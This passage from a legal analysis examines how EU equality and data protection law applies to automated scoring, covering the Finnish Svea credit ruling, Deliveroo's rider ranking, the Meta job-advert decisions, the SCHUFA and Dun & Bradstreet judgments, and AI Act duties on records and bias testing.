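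Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell take a more demanding view in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021). They read EU equality law as aiming to reduce existing inequalities, so a company should not treat past outcomes as a neutral starting point. Many fairness tests check only whether a model makes similar errors for each group when compared with recorded outcomes, so a model can pass and still carry past inequality into new decisions. They think companies should have to justify using such tests.

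Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to classify algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. They would treat a model's reliance on a feature inseparable from a protected trait as direct discrimination, for which accuracy would usually be no defence. The argument works well for a feature such as attendance at a women's college, but it is harder to apply to a model in which hundreds of features are each weakly connected with sex.

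It seems better to treat accuracy as evidence that a score serves an aim than as the aim itself. If accuracy were the aim, a company could reject any slightly less accurate alternative, and the necessity test would have little effect. The company would also not have to defend its choice of what to predict, which was the weak point of the hospital software that predicted medical costs. *Bilka* supports this approach, since the Court asked about the store's real need, not only whether its rule achieved its intended purpose.

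Hacker's expectation may still be right in many ordinary cases. If a lender predicts actual repayment, checks its predictions for each group and has looked seriously for alternatives, a national court will probably accept the score. The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether a credit score's accuracy justifies its effect on an ethnic group.

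## EU rulings on automated decisions and access to the evidence

National tribunals and equality bodies, however, have already judged several automated systems. The companies in the four best-known decisions all lost.

| Decision | System | Ground | Type of discrimination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish tribunal, 2018 | Credit score | Sex, language, age, place of residence | Direct | Statistics about groups could not replace the applicant's own finances |
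| Bologna labour court, 2020 | Deliveroo's ranking of riders | Union activity | Indirect | Deliveroo did not show how the ranking worked or why it ignored the reasons for absence |
| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, 2025 | Meta's choice of who sees job adverts | Sex | Indirect | Meta did not rebut the evidence |
| French Defender of Rights, 2025 | The same | Sex | Indirect | Recommendations, which Meta rejected |

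### A Finnish lender that scored people by group

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that an outside service calculated what share of each population group had a poor credit history and gave fewer points to groups with a larger share. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man had no record of missed payments and nobody had asked about his income, so his score depended on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

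*Algorithms in credit scoring*, by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that Svea gave economic reasons for its method. Svea also cited lenders' legal duty to check creditworthiness, relying on a Finnish rule that permits different treatment if it has a basis in legislation, an acceptable aim and proportionate means. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal accepted that aim. But it held that checking creditworthiness means looking at the applicant's own income, debts, assets and payment record, and that a lender cannot decide solely on statistics about other people. According to Equinet, the tribunal classed the practice as direct discrimination on several grounds at once.

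According to the Finnish financial regulator (FIN-FSA, 2020), the tribunal banned the use of sex without exception, called the use of native language "particularly reprehensible", and accepted the use of age mainly for young applicants. Svea had produced no evidence that living in a certain area revealed anything about an individual resident's ability to repay. Better statistics might therefore have helped Svea defend its use of residence, and perhaps age, but not sex, for much the same reason that accurate mortality tables did not justify sex-based insurance prices in Test-Achats.

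Taken literally, the objection to judging applicants by other people's behaviour would rule out all credit scoring, because even a missed payment counts against someone only because other people who missed payments went on to default. FIN-FSA reads the law more narrowly and lets banks use statistical methods to supplement a check of the customer's finances. The invented lender is in a better position than Svea because it scores income and years of credit history, which at least describe the applicant. It would still have to justify the gap between groups.

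FIN-FSA also told banks that they remain responsible even if the score comes from an outside agency. A Finnish bank therefore could not defend itself, as WinnResidential did, by saying that it trusted its supplier's report.

The tribunal backed its ban with a fine of €100,000, payable only if Svea continued the practice. Svea said it would appeal but did not. In a review published in April, FIN-FSA (2026) found that some other lenders still had not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

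### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked the coming week's shifts in an app that opened at 11:00 for some and at 15:00 or 17:00 for others. A rider's opening time depended on two indices, one for reliability and one for working at peak hours (Fava 2021, *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo*). The reliability index fell if a rider cancelled a shift less than 24 hours before it began. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy*, it made no difference whether the reason was illness, an emergency or a strike. A rider who went on strike would therefore book later the next time, when fewer shifts were left.

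Three unions sued. Fassina (2021), who runs the legal office of the union confederation behind the case, recounts in *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo* that riders had worked out how the system behaved by observing it and comparing notes with their delegates.

The Bologna court held that the ranking discriminated indirectly against riders who took part in union action, which it treated as an expression of protected beliefs. Deliveroo's system made exceptions for late cancellations caused by certain injuries or by faults in its own platform, so the court saw treating all other late cancellations alike as a choice. Deliveroo also had not explained in detail how it calculated the ranking, and the court held that a company with the burden of proof could not meet that burden with general statements about its algorithm.

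A delivery company does need to know how many riders will turn up. Deliveroo could have kept measuring reliability without counting absences due to illness or strikes, much as Boston's police could have followed a positive hair test with urine tests. The index would then have predicted attendance slightly less well, but Deliveroo offered no evidence that the difference mattered.

The unions did not need selection rates for strikers and non-strikers, because the court could see from the rule's design whom it would hurt. Purificato writes in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* that the system was declared "potentially" discriminatory, which is enough because the directives cover criteria that "would" put a group at a disadvantage. This approach suits a rule with two known indices, but it would not work for a model with 300 features that nobody outside the company has seen.

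The court ordered Deliveroo to publicise the decision and pay €50,000, even though the company had already dropped the system, according to *Italy*, a note from the International Organisation of Employers.

### Meta's job adverts

Meta's advertising system chooses which Facebook users see an advert. The campaign group Global Witness tested it by placing job adverts in six countries (CNN, 2025) and looking at who received them. Men made up 91% of the people who saw adverts for mechanics, according to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights foundation complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body.

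On 18 February 2025 the Institute found indirect sex discrimination, in an opinion that MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* discusses. Meta's own program decides who sees a job advert within the audience the advertiser has chosen. Meta's usual public answer, that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by sex, therefore does not meet the complaint. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the Institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted the program.

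Meta would have had difficulty arguing that it needed the Dutch version, because it had already changed its system for job, housing and credit adverts in the United States after lawsuits there. CHEZ had the same problem when other electricity companies moved their meters back down. Meta could reply that the American version brings employers fewer suitable applicants, but it would need figures to prove this. It would also have to defend what the program predicts. If women have clicked less often on adverts for mechanics, a program that maximises clicks will show them fewer, even though clicks don't measure who would be a good mechanic.

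France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Global Witness and two French women's organisations had complained, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The decision found that Meta's system treats users differently because of their gender, which sounds like direct discrimination, but classed it as indirect. The Finnish case was easier to classify because sex was itself a feature of the score. If Meta's program used the sex that people enter in their profiles, or something inseparable from it, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth would have a good argument for calling it direct discrimination, and Meta could then hardly justify it by pointing to better predictions.

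Neither body can force Meta to change. The French decision made recommendations and gave Meta three months to set out corrective measures (Kumararajah, *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*). Meta rejected the decision in early November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). In the Netherlands, just over three-quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination lead to some measure, according to a government letter to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). A job seeker who wants damages has to go to court, where such a finding is useful evidence but does not decide the case.

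### Three other Dutch cases

In 2023 the dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm gave people with darker skin or a non-Dutch background a smaller chance of a match, and it asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it was allowed to correct this. The Institute answered that Breeze was both allowed and required to do so. A lender that adjusts its score to narrow an ethnic gap could cite the opinion, although a lender, unlike Breeze, may have to turn away one reliable borrower to accept another.

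In the second case, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam had to shine a lamp on her face before the university's exam software would detect it. In 2022 the Institute accepted that her experience, together with research showing that face detection often works worse on darker skin, raised a presumption of indirect race discrimination. The university then analysed the software's log files, which did not show that it had worked worse for her than for others. In 2023 the Institute therefore ruled that she had not suffered discrimination through the software, though it criticised the university's handling of her complaint.

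The third case involved DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants. It used a score to pick students for checks on whether they really lived away from their parents. Students got higher scores if they were young, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, because the agency had no sound evidence that these features justified checking some students more than others.

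### When a company will not explain its decision

The court held Deliveroo's silence against the company because its riders already knew enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, but an applicant who has only a rejection letter does not know enough to raise one.

Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, applied twice for a job at a German company in 2006. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired anyone. She suspected that her sex, age or ethnic origin was the reason. In *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that the equality directives do not entitle a rejected applicant to information about who got the job. But a national court may count an employer's refusal to give any information among the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination, along with the facts that the employer did not dispute her qualifications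 and never interviewed her. The German Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013.

*Meister* helps claimants less than *Danfoss*, where a union already had pay figures for men and women. It puts some pressure on a lender that ignores every question, but probably none on one that sends a polite, vague reply.

Data protection law gives rejected applicants more information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. A company that makes such decisions must give that person, on request, meaningful information about the logic involved. The Finnish data protection ombudsman applied these rules to Svea in separate proceedings. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, reports that Svea had to explain to the rejected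 man the logic of the decision and its consequences for him.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a rejected borrower her score and a rough outline of its method but kept the features and their weights secret. It argued, as American vendors do, that it only supplied information and that banks made the decisions. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank does not know how the agency calculates the score and the agency would not have to explain it.

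That reasoning would have changed the American tenant-screening cases, where each company could say the other was responsible. But it may not cover a bank that really does weigh the score against other information, so agencies and banks have a reason to insist that a person reviews each case. SCHUFA is also a ruling on data protection, so a company can comply with it fully and still use a score that it cannot justify under equality law.

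In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was good, which was inconsistent with the refusal. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but a company could tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

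The rejected applicant from the first section scored 600 points with four years of credit history, when she needed 650. Each year of history adds 10 points, so under this ruling the lender could tell her that nine years would have got her the loan. She would then know which national statistics to look for if, like the Austrian university employee, she had no internal figures.

The right covers only the applicant's own data and the decision about her, so she still would not know how many people from each group the lender accepts, or whether it had rejected a fairer score. To learn more, she would have to pool explanations with other applicants, as Deliveroo's riders pooled their observations, or persuade a court to order disclosure.

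The Court also held that Austrian law could not generally exclude access where it would endanger a business secret. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. American judges reach a similar compromise through protective orders, but usually only after a lawsuit has survived its early stages.

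### Records under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, will oblige companies to create much of the evidence that claimants now lack. It classes as high-risk most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, target job adverts, screen applicants or allocate work according to people's behaviour. The company that develops such a system, the provider, will have to keep records that could help either side:

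| Record | Use to a claimant | Use to a defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of the training data for bias | Shows what the company knew about gaps in the data | Shows that it looked for them and acted |
| Technical documentation, including what the system optimises, design choices and test reports | Reveals the real target, such as cost instead of illness | Supports the stated aim and the choice of model |
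| Accuracy, including for particular groups | May reveal that the score works worse for one group | Shows that the score predicts its target |
| Logs of the system's operation | Helps reconstruct individual decisions | May show that the system worked properly, as the exam logs did |

A lender will also have to assess a credit score's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. An assessment that identified a risk to one ethnic group but proposed no measures to address it would be hard to defend in court.

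None of these records would settle whether a score is necessary. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a company can meet that requirement even if its score produces a large disparity and a fairer alternative exists. The documentation would be most useful to a claimant if it recorded the models the provider rejected, but the Act does not require a search for the least discriminatory model. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may provide simplified documentation.

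Claimants will not be able to demand the technical file themselves. The Act gives equality bodies and similar authorities a right to obtain documents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that the equality body asks the authority that supervises AI systems, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. It is therefore worthwhile for a claimant to involve an equality body early. An ombudsman brought the Finnish case, unions brought the Deliveroo case and campaign groups brought the two Meta cases. Organisations like these can collect evidence that no single applicant has.

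The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to areas such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an equality body can ask for documents that the Act requires, but few companies will have had to write them.

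The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them. The amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not this right, so companies can argue that the right does not yet apply to anything. For now, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the safer basis for a request.

A credit score in use before December 2027 will be subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore avoid the duties by keeping its old score, but would take them on if it switched to a redesigned, less discriminatory one. Equality law gives the lender a reason to switch, because it would still have to show that the old score was necessary.

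The AI Act may never cover some simple scores. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the definition of an AI system, which must be one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A table of points that employees wrote by hand probably does not do this, and a scorecard that a program derived from data is a harder case. The Platform Work Directive, with an implementation deadline of 2 December 2026 for member states, will give riders and other platform workers separate rights to information about automated systems.

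### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To test a score for ethnic bias, a lender needs data on its applicants' ethnic origin, a special category of data that the GDPR normally bars companies from processing. Religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership are also special categories. Sex and age are not, so a lender cannot cite data protection law as the reason it has never compared its results for men and women.

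The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The 2026 amendment replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and to companies that only use a system. A bank that buys its score from an agency can now use such data to test the score on its own applicants. The EU postponed the high-risk duties but not this permission.

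The company must show that the test is strictly necessary and could not be done properly with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit access to the data, give other parties no access, protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, and record its reasons. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

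The new article states that it creates no duty to test for bias for companies that only use a system, or for systems outside the high-risk class. However, a lender that never tests will have less evidence to offer a court, and will find it harder to argue that the law prevented it from testing. The article also does not settle how far a company may go in correcting a bias. It permits the use of ethnic data for that purpose, but whether the resulting score discriminates against anyone else still depends on equality law.

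The duty to delete the data creates a problem for both sides of a later lawsuit. Suppose the invented lender tests five candidate scores, picks one with an impact ratio of 0.86 and then deletes its records of ethnic origin. Two years later, a claimant's expert could not repeat the comparison, and the lender could not rerun it to prove that the other four were worse. Keeping the totals for each group, the candidate scores and the test code would be sensible, since these need not identify anybody.
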